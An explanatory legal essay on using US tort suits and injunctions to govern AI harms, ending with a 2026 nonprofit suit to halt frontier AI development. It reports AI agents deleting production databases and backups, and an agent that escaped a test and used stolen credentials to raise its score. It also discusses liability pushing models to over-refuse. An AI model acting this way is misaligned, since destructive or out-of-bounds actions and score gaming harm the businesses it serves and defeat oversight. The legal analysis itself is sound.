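# Can Courts Deal with AI Harms That Have Not Happened Yet? Lawsuits as a Way to Govern AI

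## What does it mean to govern AI through lawsuits?

Governing AI through lawsuits means leaving the limits on AI companies largely to courts, which act when someone brings a claim. In the United States, most claims about injury and damage fall under tort law, which lets people sue someone who has wrongfully harmed them, even if the two never had a contract. Judges made most of this law, case by case, and each state has its own version. It applies to AI even without a statute about AI. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone, including companies that train AI models, already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property.

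Lawyers distinguish *ex post* liability, which a court imposes after harm has occurred, from *ex ante* regulation, which sets rules beforehand, such as required tests, audits or licences. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the existing *ex ante* regulation of the most capable models "anemic" and expects tort law to do most of the governing until that changes. Solow-Niederman, in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024), argues that judges already regulate AI whenever they decide who may sue over it and which injuries count, so she thinks it is a mistake to treat lawsuits as a stopgap that might be needed one day.

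### One case from injury to judgment

A hypothetical company, Harlan Freight, uses an AI agent to tidy its customer files. An agent is a program that takes actions on a computer to carry out a task, with little or no supervision. This agent runs on a model from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A smaller software firm built the agent and sold it to Harlan. The agent misreads its task and deletes four years of delivery records, along with the backups. Harlan spends $400,000 rebuilding what it can and loses $1.1 million in business.

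Real companies have had similar incidents. In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives, according to the engineer testing it, whose account appears in Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). In April 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. A 30-hour outage followed, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS fared better than Harlan, and PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* credits the firm's cloud provider with the good outcome.

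Harlan sues the developer for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Harlan must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that Harlan suffered a loss.

Duty may be the hardest part, though it looks easy, because negligence law protects bodies and property better than it protects against purely financial loss, which lawyers call pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case in which accountants carelessly prepared an audit report and a lender lost money relying on it. The lender recovered nothing because it had no special relationship with the accountants. The rule doesn't cover financial loss that follows from damage to the plaintiff's property, so Harlan can claim the whole $1.5 million if deleted records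 count as damaged property. If the court sees only lost money, Harlan may get nothing from a developer it never dealt with. Dealing with the developer directly would not have guaranteed recovery either, since a contract can limit the duty. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter liability, complains in its *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) that developers use business contracts to disclaim responsibility and push it onto smaller firms.

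To prove breach, Harlan has to show what a careful developer would have done differently, perhaps training the model to stop and ask before any irreversible deletion. The Replit and PocketOS episodes help because they put the whole industry on notice. Courts also treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that American courts measure care by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice, so the developer needs a better defense than that its competitors do the same. But most of the evidence sits on the developer's own servers. Harlan can demand documents and testimony through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but must then pay experts to interpret them. Ramakrishnan expects that a plaintiff with an egregious malfunction will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. He worries about the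 expense, which lowers the settlement she can get and may stop her from suing at all. He proposes that proof of a clear malfunction should be enough to reach the jury, without further proof of carelessness.

To prove causation, Harlan must show that the developer's carelessness led to the deletion and that a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated harm of that general kind, which is called foreseeability. Several parties contributed to the deletion. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would divide responsibility by tracing who decided what. The developer chose the training goals and data, the software firm chose the agent's standing instructions and safeguards, and the user chose the request. A jury might put 50 percent of the fault on the developer, 30 percent on the software firm and 20 percent on Harlan, which had given the agent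 the password to its backups. If each party is liable only for its own share, the developer owes $750,000.

That sum is compensatory damages, money that makes up for the plaintiff's loss. If the developer had behaved much worse than carelessly, a jury might add punitive damages, which go beyond the loss to punish and deter. Harlan could also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Here, the court might order the developer to block deletions that no human has confirmed. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, called the injunction "a much greater constraint on activity than the risk of future liability" in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), since a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court.

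Harlan's suit will most likely settle before judgment. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that the vast majority of viable tort claims do. The developer would pay an agreed sum, Harlan would drop the suit, and no judge would decide whether deleted records are property.

Harlan's lawyers would probably plead two other theories besides negligence. The first, strict liability, makes defendants liable for harm they caused even if they took reasonable care. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. The Future of Life Institute wants frontier AI on that list, but courts rarely add to it, and they are unlikely to add an agent that tidies files.

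Products liability, the law on defective products, is strict only in part, as Sharkey (2024) shows in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. It is strict for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its blueprint, like a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. For design defects, where the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous, and for failures to warn, most courts now apply tests close to negligence. Harlan would first have to persuade the court that software is a product and not a service, and then argue that the design was defective. No state court had clearly resolved the first question when Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026, and he concludes that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one rule should cover the whole field and would apply negligence,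 products liability or strict liability depending on the setting.

### The case against relying on courts

Harlan's suit illustrates the three parts of the objection to governing AI this way. First, litigation addresses harm that has already happened, in this case the deletion. Second, cases are decided on their particular facts. This one may depend on Harlan's password and backups, which reveal little about AI agents in general. Third, litigation binds or compensates few people. A judgment here would order one developer to pay one freight company, and other firms that lost records the same week would get nothing unless they sued too.

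Chayes gave the classic statement of this view in order to argue against it. In this view, "litigation is retrospective" and a judgment affects only the parties. Chayes thought this was "no doubt overdrawn" even as history, and plainly wrong about much of what federal judges were doing by the 1970s. In cases on school segregation, employment discrimination and prisons, judges were issuing continuing orders that governed future conduct and affected many people who were not in the courtroom. The three-part claim therefore fits a suit for damages, like Harlan's, much better than it fits the work of courts as a whole.

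Ramakrishnan's criticism of AI litigation is perhaps the most telling, because he defends negligence as the best available tort rule. He still judges *ex post* liability alone to be "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", since a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to investigate what its models might do. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, objects mainly to the delay. Criticism also comes from opponents of heavy regulation. R Street's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* criticises the reliance on case-by-case adjudication, though it grants that this approach would be hard to contest if courts were expert and efficient and plaintiffs sued only with good reason.

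Other writers count the same traits partly as strengths. A regulator has to keep its requirements up to date before anything goes wrong, while a judge can examine what went wrong and decide in detail what adequate care would have been. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think this is valuable where technology changes fast, though they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. AEI's *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* credits the common law, which judges make through their decisions, with not locking in premature assumptions about how AI will develop. Solow-Niederman sees both a benefit and a risk in courts' dependence on the facts of each case. A real plaintiff's account of what a system did to her can replace speculation, but its vivid details may be unrepresentative and lead a judge to a rule that suits later cases badly. A panel that the research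 organisation RAND convened in October 2024 split along similar lines. In the summary by Saunders-Medina (2025), *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, participants praised the flexibility of courts and complained that judges lack technical expertise and act only after harm.

A focus on past harm is also what an injured person needs. A rule that prevents future deletions does not compensate Harlan for the one that already happened. *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* (2025) criticizes AI policies that concentrate on prevention, arguing that people whom a system has already harmed also need a remedy.

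### Judging a harm and having the power to prevent it

If Harlan wins on every point, the court will have decided who is responsible for the deletion. But no judge had a say beforehand in how the developer tested its model, when it released the model, or what the agent could do without asking. A legal system can be good at deciding responsibility while largely lacking the power to control conduct.

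In his article, Hilbert argues that existing legal doctrines can already settle who is responsible for most AI harms, since every system reflects choices that identifiable people made. Even so, he concludes that severe or very widespread harms call for "preventive authority that litigation cannot supply", and proposes a specialised agency. One of his comparisons is with aircraft hijacking. The United States had dozens of hijackings a year until mandatory passenger screening began in 1973, and almost none afterwards. Courts could have decided what each airline owed each passenger without stopping the hijackings.

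Courts' power to assign responsibility for harm overlaps with their power to prevent it. The prospect of paying damages influences even companies that no court has ever ordered to do anything, though how strongly is disputed. An injunction goes further by giving a judge control over what a defendant does next, but a plaintiff must first ask for it and meet the legal conditions. The question is whether courts can reduce the risk of AI harms that have not yet happened when their main power is to assign responsibility afterwards and their power to prevent harm depends on someone coming forward in time.

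### Three kinds of future harm

The answer may vary with the harm, because "not yet happened" covers very different states of knowledge.

Some future harms are *familiar*, meaning that people know the kind of harm but are uncertain how often it will occur and to whom. Another deleted database, after the Replit and PocketOS incidents, would be a familiar harm, as would some psychological harm from chatbots. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which he calculates to be 630,000 of 900 million users. No one knows how many of them the chatbot made worse, but the danger itself is now known.

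*Predicted* harms are ones that informed people have described but nobody has observed. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide. By October 2026, Hilbert had reported that a cybersecurity agent broke out of containment during a test in which its safety filters were deliberately switched off. Trying to raise its test score, the agent used stolen credentials to enter an unrelated company's systems, taking some 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. Escape from a test is now a familiar harm, while predicted harms still include mass death from a biological weapon that an AI model helped to build and a model permanently evading human control.

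The last group is *unimagined* harms, which nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can give a current example, but there are past ones in medicine. Sharkey describes how new risks of a drug are discovered after regulators have approved it, once a larger and more varied population starts taking it. She quotes the US Supreme Court's observation that state tort suits "uncover unknown drug hazards". Unimagined harms are as hard for regulators to deal with as for judges, because regulators cannot write a test for a danger they have not thought of.

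Which group a harm falls into depends on whose knowledge counts. Ramakrishnan stresses that much of the expertise and information about frontier AI is held by the companies that build it. A failure that one developer's engineers have seen a dozen times in private testing may be only a prediction to outside researchers, and Harlan Freight may never have imagined it.

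## How can a judgment about past harm change future conduct?

Even if Harlan Freight wins its suit, its delivery records stay deleted. The judgment can help the next freight company only by changing what people who took no part in the case do, such as the developer's managers, its rivals, their customers and government officials. The effect lawyers and economists discuss most is deterrence. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money on preventing it.

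### The arithmetic of deterrence

The usual starting point is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. A federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner had been careless to leave nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the answer depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually compare B with the reduction in expected harm.

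Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on extra testing that would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the size, would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million. The testing costs less than the $2.5 million reduction in expected harm, so by Hand's reasoning a developer that skips it is careless. If every victim recovers full damages, the developer's expected liability also falls by $2.5 million, so it would save money by doing the testing.

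In practice, a developer pays only for harm that victims notice, trace to it, and sue over successfully. Suppose that 80 percent of the loss falls on people who can identify the developer, that 70 percent of that loss leads to a suit, and that those suits recover 70 percent of what the plaintiffs lost. The developer then pays for about 40 percent of the harm. The testing now saves it only $1 million in expected liability, so it does not spend the $2 million. With these figures, victims would have to recover 80 percent of their total losses before the testing paid for itself.

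The calculation depends on the liability rule. The $1 million figure applies under strict liability, where the developer also pays for accidents that happen despite the testing. Under negligence, a developer that has tested carefully owes nothing for those accidents. Testing would then eliminate its entire expected liability of $2 million (40 percent of $5 million) and would just break even. Negligence loses this advantage if the court can tell which accidents the testing would have prevented and awards damages only for those.

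Punitive damages could close the gap in theory. If victims recover 40 percent of their losses on average, awards of two and a half times the loss would restore the full incentive. But juries award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, not to make up for victims who never sue. They also seldom apply Hand's formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. A company's lawyers have to predict what a jury will decide years later, with an injured plaintiff in the courtroom.

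Liability can also deter too much. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user uses an answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse, even though most users who ask would have benefited. The developer would pay for the harmful answers but collect only a little of the value of the good ones. This is one of his main reasons for preferring negligence, under which the developer should owe nothing for a justified answer, at least when the jury gets it right.

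Strict liability has an advantage over negligence when the danger comes from how much people do a risky activity rather than how carefully they do it. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route exposes more pedestrians to danger, but few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. Under strict liability, he would pay for the extra risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for frontier AI, thinks the same gap in negligence law lets developers escape responsibility for choosing to release a dangerous model, as long as they release it carefully. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. His reading seems better for a model that testing cannot make safe, since the careful choice is not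 to release it. But juries would then have to make a very large judgment about risks and benefits.

### Where liability works as well as regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the threat of damages controls risk as well as a regulator could. He compared liability and regulation by considering who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, how likely the injurer is to avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

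The case for liability is stronger when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because liability lets companies choose the precautions. Frontier developers do understand their models better than any agency. But Ramakrishnan warns that they may avoid investigating risks for fear of lawsuits, which would shrink this advantage. A test that reveals a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence of causation. It also proves that the developer knew about the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. The same test can help the developer in court as proof of diligence, so developers also have a reason to test. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same mixed incentives, but regulators can require them to test. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could discourage developers from avoiding investigation by imposing extra damages on those that failed to investigate and harmed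 someone.

Ability to pay favors regulation when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets and insurance, since damages it could never pay cannot influence it.

Defendants are likely to escape suit when harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace, and for AI this depends partly on how the developer releases its model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and letting customers use the model only through the company's own servers. The servers can log what people do, so if a criminal uses the model through them for a cyberattack, the logs may prove which model was responsible. If he runs a published copy on his own machine, his victims may never find out. Because victims must prove causation, the developer is better protected from suits if it chooses the release method with the greater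 risk of misuse. Negligence law reduces this advantage, because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless, but the victims still have to identify the model first.

Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation, because a regulator has to supervise every company, including those that will never hurt anyone, while courts spend money only when someone is hurt and sues. But each suit is expensive. R Street estimates that lawyers and overhead take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in the American tort system. Even if the true figure is much lower, getting each dollar to a victim costs society a lot.

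Shavell concluded that neither system is better on all four counts and that societies should generally use both. His comparison also helps to sort AI harms by how well liability can handle them. It can handle Harlan's deleted records well, since Harlan knows what happened and whose model did it, and has lost a sum that the developer can afford to pay. It is poorly suited to damage from a computer worm written with an anonymous copy of a published model.

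Some proposals for regulation depend on the threat of liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that developers who volunteer for oversight by government-authorized private bodies should be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection is an incentive only for developers who fear those suits.

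### What lawsuits bring to light

During the 1990s, while several countries were reconsidering their malpractice laws, doctors' organizations lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability, even though strict liability makes it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), think the doctors were protecting their reputations, which they can't insure as they can insure against damages. Under strict liability, the court asks only whether the treatment caused the harm. Under negligence, it also examines what the doctor knew and how her work compares with that of her colleagues, which gives future patients information they can use.

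A company does not always lose business over bad news. Someone has to uncover the facts and spread them, and the audience has to believe the source and conclude that the problem will probably happen again. Litigation helps at each stage. Discovery can turn up internal emails and damaging testimony. Reporters can quote court documents accurately with little fear of a libel suit, and readers tend to trust such documents. A court's account of how the harm happened helps outsiders judge whether the cause was bad luck or bad management. Jacob and Shapira illustrate why the cause matters with a 1989 study of airline crashes by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney. An airline's share price fell by a statistically significant amount when the *Wall Street Journal* blamed an internal cause such as poor maintenance, but the market did not react negatively when the newspaper blamed the weather or the airport's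 ground crew.

Regulators also use this information. DuPont released a toxic chemical called C8 for decades while making Teflon, without telling the public or the authorities. A farmer who lived beside its plant in West Virginia sued, and his lawyers obtained internal documents that revealed the chemical's dangers. The resulting publicity eventually pushed the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate it. Damages to one farmer would hardly have changed the chemical industry. The lawsuit mattered to other people mainly because the information it uncovered reached an agency that could act for all of them.

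Car safety recalls, in which manufacturers repair a defect in every affected vehicle, provide a broader record. Reynolds (2017) studied how lawsuits contribute to them in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*. According to the summary in Center for Justice & Democracy's *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), recalls that follow litigation are on average four times larger than others, and the vast majority involve more dangerous defects. Examples include the recalls of Takata airbags and General Motors' faulty ignition switches. The center campaigns for the right to sue, and the figures do not prove that lawsuits caused the larger recalls, since lawyers look for widespread and serious defects. The individual histories are better evidence. Jacob and Shapira write that the ignition problem had been known for years in a heavily regulated industry before lawsuits by victims'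 families made it clear enough for regulators to intervene.

Reynolds also found that the legal test affects how thoroughly plaintiffs' lawyers investigate. If they must show that a design's risks outweighed its benefits, they usually have to hire an engineer to examine it, and the engineer may find something that nobody outside the company knew. Caps on damages make an expensive investigation less worthwhile. It is unclear how many lives the recalls save, since vehicle faults play no part in the overwhelming majority of crashes (Cato Institute, 2009).

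### Why publicity may be a weak restraint on AI developers

Ramakrishnan quotes a claim that several studies have found reputational harm to be a stronger deterrent than the money companies lose in court. But one of the two works cited for this claim is about criminal fraud, where reputation should matter most. Jacob and Shapira report that share prices drop sharply when a company cheats its customers or investors but only mildly when it pollutes or bribes foreign officials. Customers have more reason to leave a company that may hurt them next than one that hurts strangers.

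This is bad news for the control of catastrophic AI risk. Harlan can switch to another developer after losing its records. But a hospital whose computers go down because of a worm may never have been a customer of the developer whose model wrote it, and the developer's customers may be happy with the product. They may also have no better alternative, since there are few frontier developers and all of them could face similar accusations. Even where customers do react, the effect on the developer can fade. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic 2021) estimates that reputation makes up 8.3 percent of a firm's value. In its model, a recall lowers the firm's price and value, and both then recover steadily until the next defect.

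The information courts produce also has to be reliable. Fluet and Mungan (2025), in *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*, show that outsiders learn more from an inquiry into fault than from strict liability only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is good enough. Otherwise, the inquiry adds noise. Evidence about a model's training is difficult to interpret, and Ramakrishnan warns that plaintiffs may struggle to find independent experts because so many people with the right knowledge have worked for frontier developers or depend on them for access to models. If no qualified expert challenges the developer's experts on its testing, a jury could clear a careless developer and reassure its customers.

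Most suits settle. Jacob and Shapira describe an Israeli study that found malpractice settlements were larger than verdicts for matching accidents. They think defendants paid the difference to avoid a public finding of negligence. A settlement can still change conduct through its terms. According to Jotwell, state attorneys general recently settled a case against Meta for money and measures such as age verification, but the deal ended the trial before the jury could consider the company's conduct.

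A case that settles sets no precedent either. If Harlan's case produced a published ruling that deleted records count as property, every later plaintiff with deleted records could cite it, at least in the same state. The ruling would raise the share of losses that victims recover. If that share rose from the 40 percent in the earlier arithmetic to more than 80 percent, the $2 million of testing would become worth buying, including for developers that Harlan never sued.

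### Evidence on whether liability improves safety

Medicine offers some of the best evidence, because American states changed their malpractice laws at different times. Researchers can compare states that capped damages with states that did not, and see whether their injury rates diverge after the caps begin. If the prospect of paying damages keeps hospitals careful, injuries should increase under the caps.

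In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that, between 2003 and 2005, capped damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses. Using standard government indicators, they found that preventable harm to hospital patients generally rose in those states relative to the comparison states.

Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena got a weaker result in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016). In hospital discharge records, they found no evidence that care got worse after states capped damages, but care did seem to improve where a change in the law held doctors to a higher standard. This fits Jacob and Shapira's argument that a court's questions about a defendant's conduct can matter more than the size of the award.

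In a third study, *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited* (2017), Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman examined nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. They looked at defensive medicine, meaning the tests and procedures that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If the fear of large awards drives defensive medicine, spending should have fallen. Spending by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, did not change significantly for hospital care and rose by about 4 percent for doctors' services. Jacob and Shapira conclude that doctors fear exposure in court more than the award. It is equally possible that doctors worry little about awards because their insurers cover them.

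None of these studies compares a world with malpractice liability to one without it. A cap lowers some awards and leaves the rest of the system in place, so a null result does not mean that states could abolish liability without harming patients. Liability probably has a modest effect on safety, and changing the amount of money at stake is probably an unreliable way to increase that effect. AI developers might respond more strongly than doctors do if they pay more of the damages themselves.

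Information from lawsuits also has measurable effects, although these don't necessarily make anyone safer. In a 2012 study that Jacob and Shapira summarize, David Dranove and two colleagues showed that after obstetricians were found negligent, their mix of patients shifted from the privately insured toward those whose care the government paid for. The negligence finding cost the doctors income, as deterrence requires, but it may simply have moved the risk to women with less choice of doctor.

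Hospitals injure enough patients for researchers and hospital managers to detect a change in the rate. Medicine is therefore a reasonable guide to familiar AI harms, such as deleted databases, but a poor guide to the $500 million harm in the example. If ten developers each ran a 1 percent annual risk of causing that harm, it would happen about once a decade. If liability persuaded all ten to buy the testing, it would happen about once every two decades, and detecting the difference could take most of a century.

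## Can a court stop AI development before any harm occurs?

For very rare harms, nobody may ever be able to tell whether the threat of damages is working. An injunction is a more direct tool. For centuries, English and American judges have granted injunctions against harm that is only threatened, which lawyers call *quia timet* injunctions, from the Latin for "because he fears". If a neighbor starts digging away the soil that holds up a house, the owner can seek an injunction before the walls crack. The law therefore allows lawsuits before harm occurs, but whether they can work in practice for AI depends on how much a plaintiff must prove about a harm that has never happened.

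### What a plaintiff must prove

In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer needed clean water from the River Irwell. Upstream, a chemical firm was piling waste on the bank, and after some years the heap would give off a noxious liquid. The judge refused an injunction because he wanted proof that the danger was imminent and that the damage would be very substantial. He thought the firm might keep the liquid out of the river, or chemists might learn to make it harmless before it began to flow. If the danger came closer, the manufacturer could sue again.

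An AI company could make much the same argument about safety research today. The argument is weaker if the harm would be sudden, because the plaintiff may not get a second chance to sue.

American courts have sometimes gone further. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous-waste landfill and dig up the waste. State and federal regulators had approved the site, and the disaster the villagers feared had not happened. But the landfill lay above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground could sink and that the chemicals could react and explode. The court found that serious harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the test too strict. He thought that the more severe the possible harm, the less likely it should have to be before a court can act. A court could then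 block a site for a 5 percent chance of mass poisoning, but not for a 5 percent chance of bad smells. This is close to Learned Hand's reasoning about barges, applied before the accident. It is the most helpful version of the law for anyone worried about catastrophic AI harm.

The US Supreme Court has been stricter. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it lifted limits that lower courts had placed on the Navy's sonar training to protect whales. It held that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case is decided, must show that irreparable harm is likely and not merely possible. She must also show that she will probably win, that the balance of hardship favors her, and that the order is in the public interest. California's courts use a looser test that weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime,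 so a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other.

Preliminary orders are also hard to obtain because California normally requires the plaintiff to post a bond, from which the defendant can recover its losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. A pause of several months could cost a frontier developer billions of dollars, more than any charity could cover. The state does not have to post a bond, and neither does a plaintiff who wins a permanent injunction after trial.

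### Who can sue over a future injury

Federal courts will not consider a danger from AI unless the plaintiff has standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case, usually an actual or imminent injury. This rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies".

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is the leading decision on injuries that have not happened yet. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They expected the government to pick up their own calls and emails with people abroad, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they had no standing to sue. A future injury had to be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on five guesses: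 that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law rather than another, that a special court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that the plaintiffs would be party to the intercepted conversation. Their travel costs did not give them standing either, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is too speculative. The Court conceded in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and courts have since treated this as an alternative test.

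A federal suit to prevent human extinction would depend on a similar chain of guesses. The company would have to build a much more capable model, the model would have to act against its makers' wishes, their safeguards would have to fail, and the model would have to kill people, including the plaintiff, before anyone could stop it. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urged caution about suing before a disaster.

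In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court treated damages and injunctions differently. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of them. By another vote of five to four, the Court held that only those 1,853 people could recover damages for the reports. The others had faced a risk that TransUnion would send such a report about them, but it never did. The Court added that someone exposed to a future harm may seek an injunction to prevent it if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Federal law therefore leaves some room for suits to prevent an AI harm, but almost none for suits seeking damages for the risk alone.

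To get an injunction in federal court, a plaintiff who has already been harmed must still show that the harm is likely to happen to them again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man police had choked unconscious during a traffic stop could sue for damages but could not get an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. If Harlan Freight stopped using AI agents after losing its records, a federal court would probably refuse its request for an order on deletions, even though other companies still needed one.

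Article III does not bind state courts. California's constitution has no equivalent clause, and the state's legislature and voters largely decide who may bring which claims. Other states follow the federal test more closely. A defendant may still try to move a state case to federal court, as happened when Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. A federal judge returned that case to state court in September 2026, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). Moving a case and then showing that the plaintiff lacks federal standing would gain a defendant little, because the judge would normally send the case back instead of dismissing it.

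### The suit against five AI companies

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a state court in San Francisco to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The plaintiffs in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

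The nonprofits' claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and applies to anyone who has engaged in one or "proposes to engage" in one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two are letting AI systems improve themselves and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community.

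Much of the nonprofits' evidence of danger comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction." The nonprofits also quote a warning that Anthropic filed with the securities regulator two days before the suit, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

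A plaintiff can generally use a chief executive's words about the business against his own company, even though courts usually exclude second-hand statements as hearsay. These statements will also make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But Altman spoke several months before he co-founded OpenAI, and his words prove nothing against Google. Companies that sell shares also have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of. None of the statements is an estimate of what a particular company's next model will do. Amodei's 25 percent covers everything anyone may ever do with AI, and Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, points out that he gives a 75 percent chance of things going well.

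News reports differ on the court order the nonprofits want. Swenson describes a ban on developing or deploying new models. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) describes a ban on further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which would also seem to rule out improvements to existing models. By November 13, no defendant had filed a response and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. Meta declined to comment. The nonprofits' claims about the defendants, including those about recent incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems, are therefore allegations, though OpenAI has acknowledged some of the incidents.

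### How well the suit fits California law

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Voters then restricted private suits to people who have "lost money or property" because of the practice they are challenging. Private plaintiffs therefore cannot sue under this law over the risk of extinction, because nobody has yet lost money or property to it.

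The nonprofits say instead that they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' AI. This argument would be weak under *Clapper*, and the US Supreme Court rejected a similar one in 2024 from anti-abortion doctors' groups challenging the approval of the drug mifepristone. California's Supreme Court accepts such arguments more readily. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), it allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy on referrals. An organization can sue on this basis if it spent the resources responding to a practice that threatened its genuine, preexisting mission, and not on preparing the lawsuit.

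Under that rule, at least one of the four nonprofits has a good chance of being allowed to sue. Public Citizen has worked on consumer safety since the 1970s, long before frontier models existed. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more trouble, because the defendants can say that it exists to campaign about AI risk and so has diverted no resources from other work. The injury that would let the nonprofits sue also doesn't match the harm they want to prevent. They may have lost staff time to chatbots and hacking agents that already exist, but the order they seek is aimed mainly at systems that have not been built yet.

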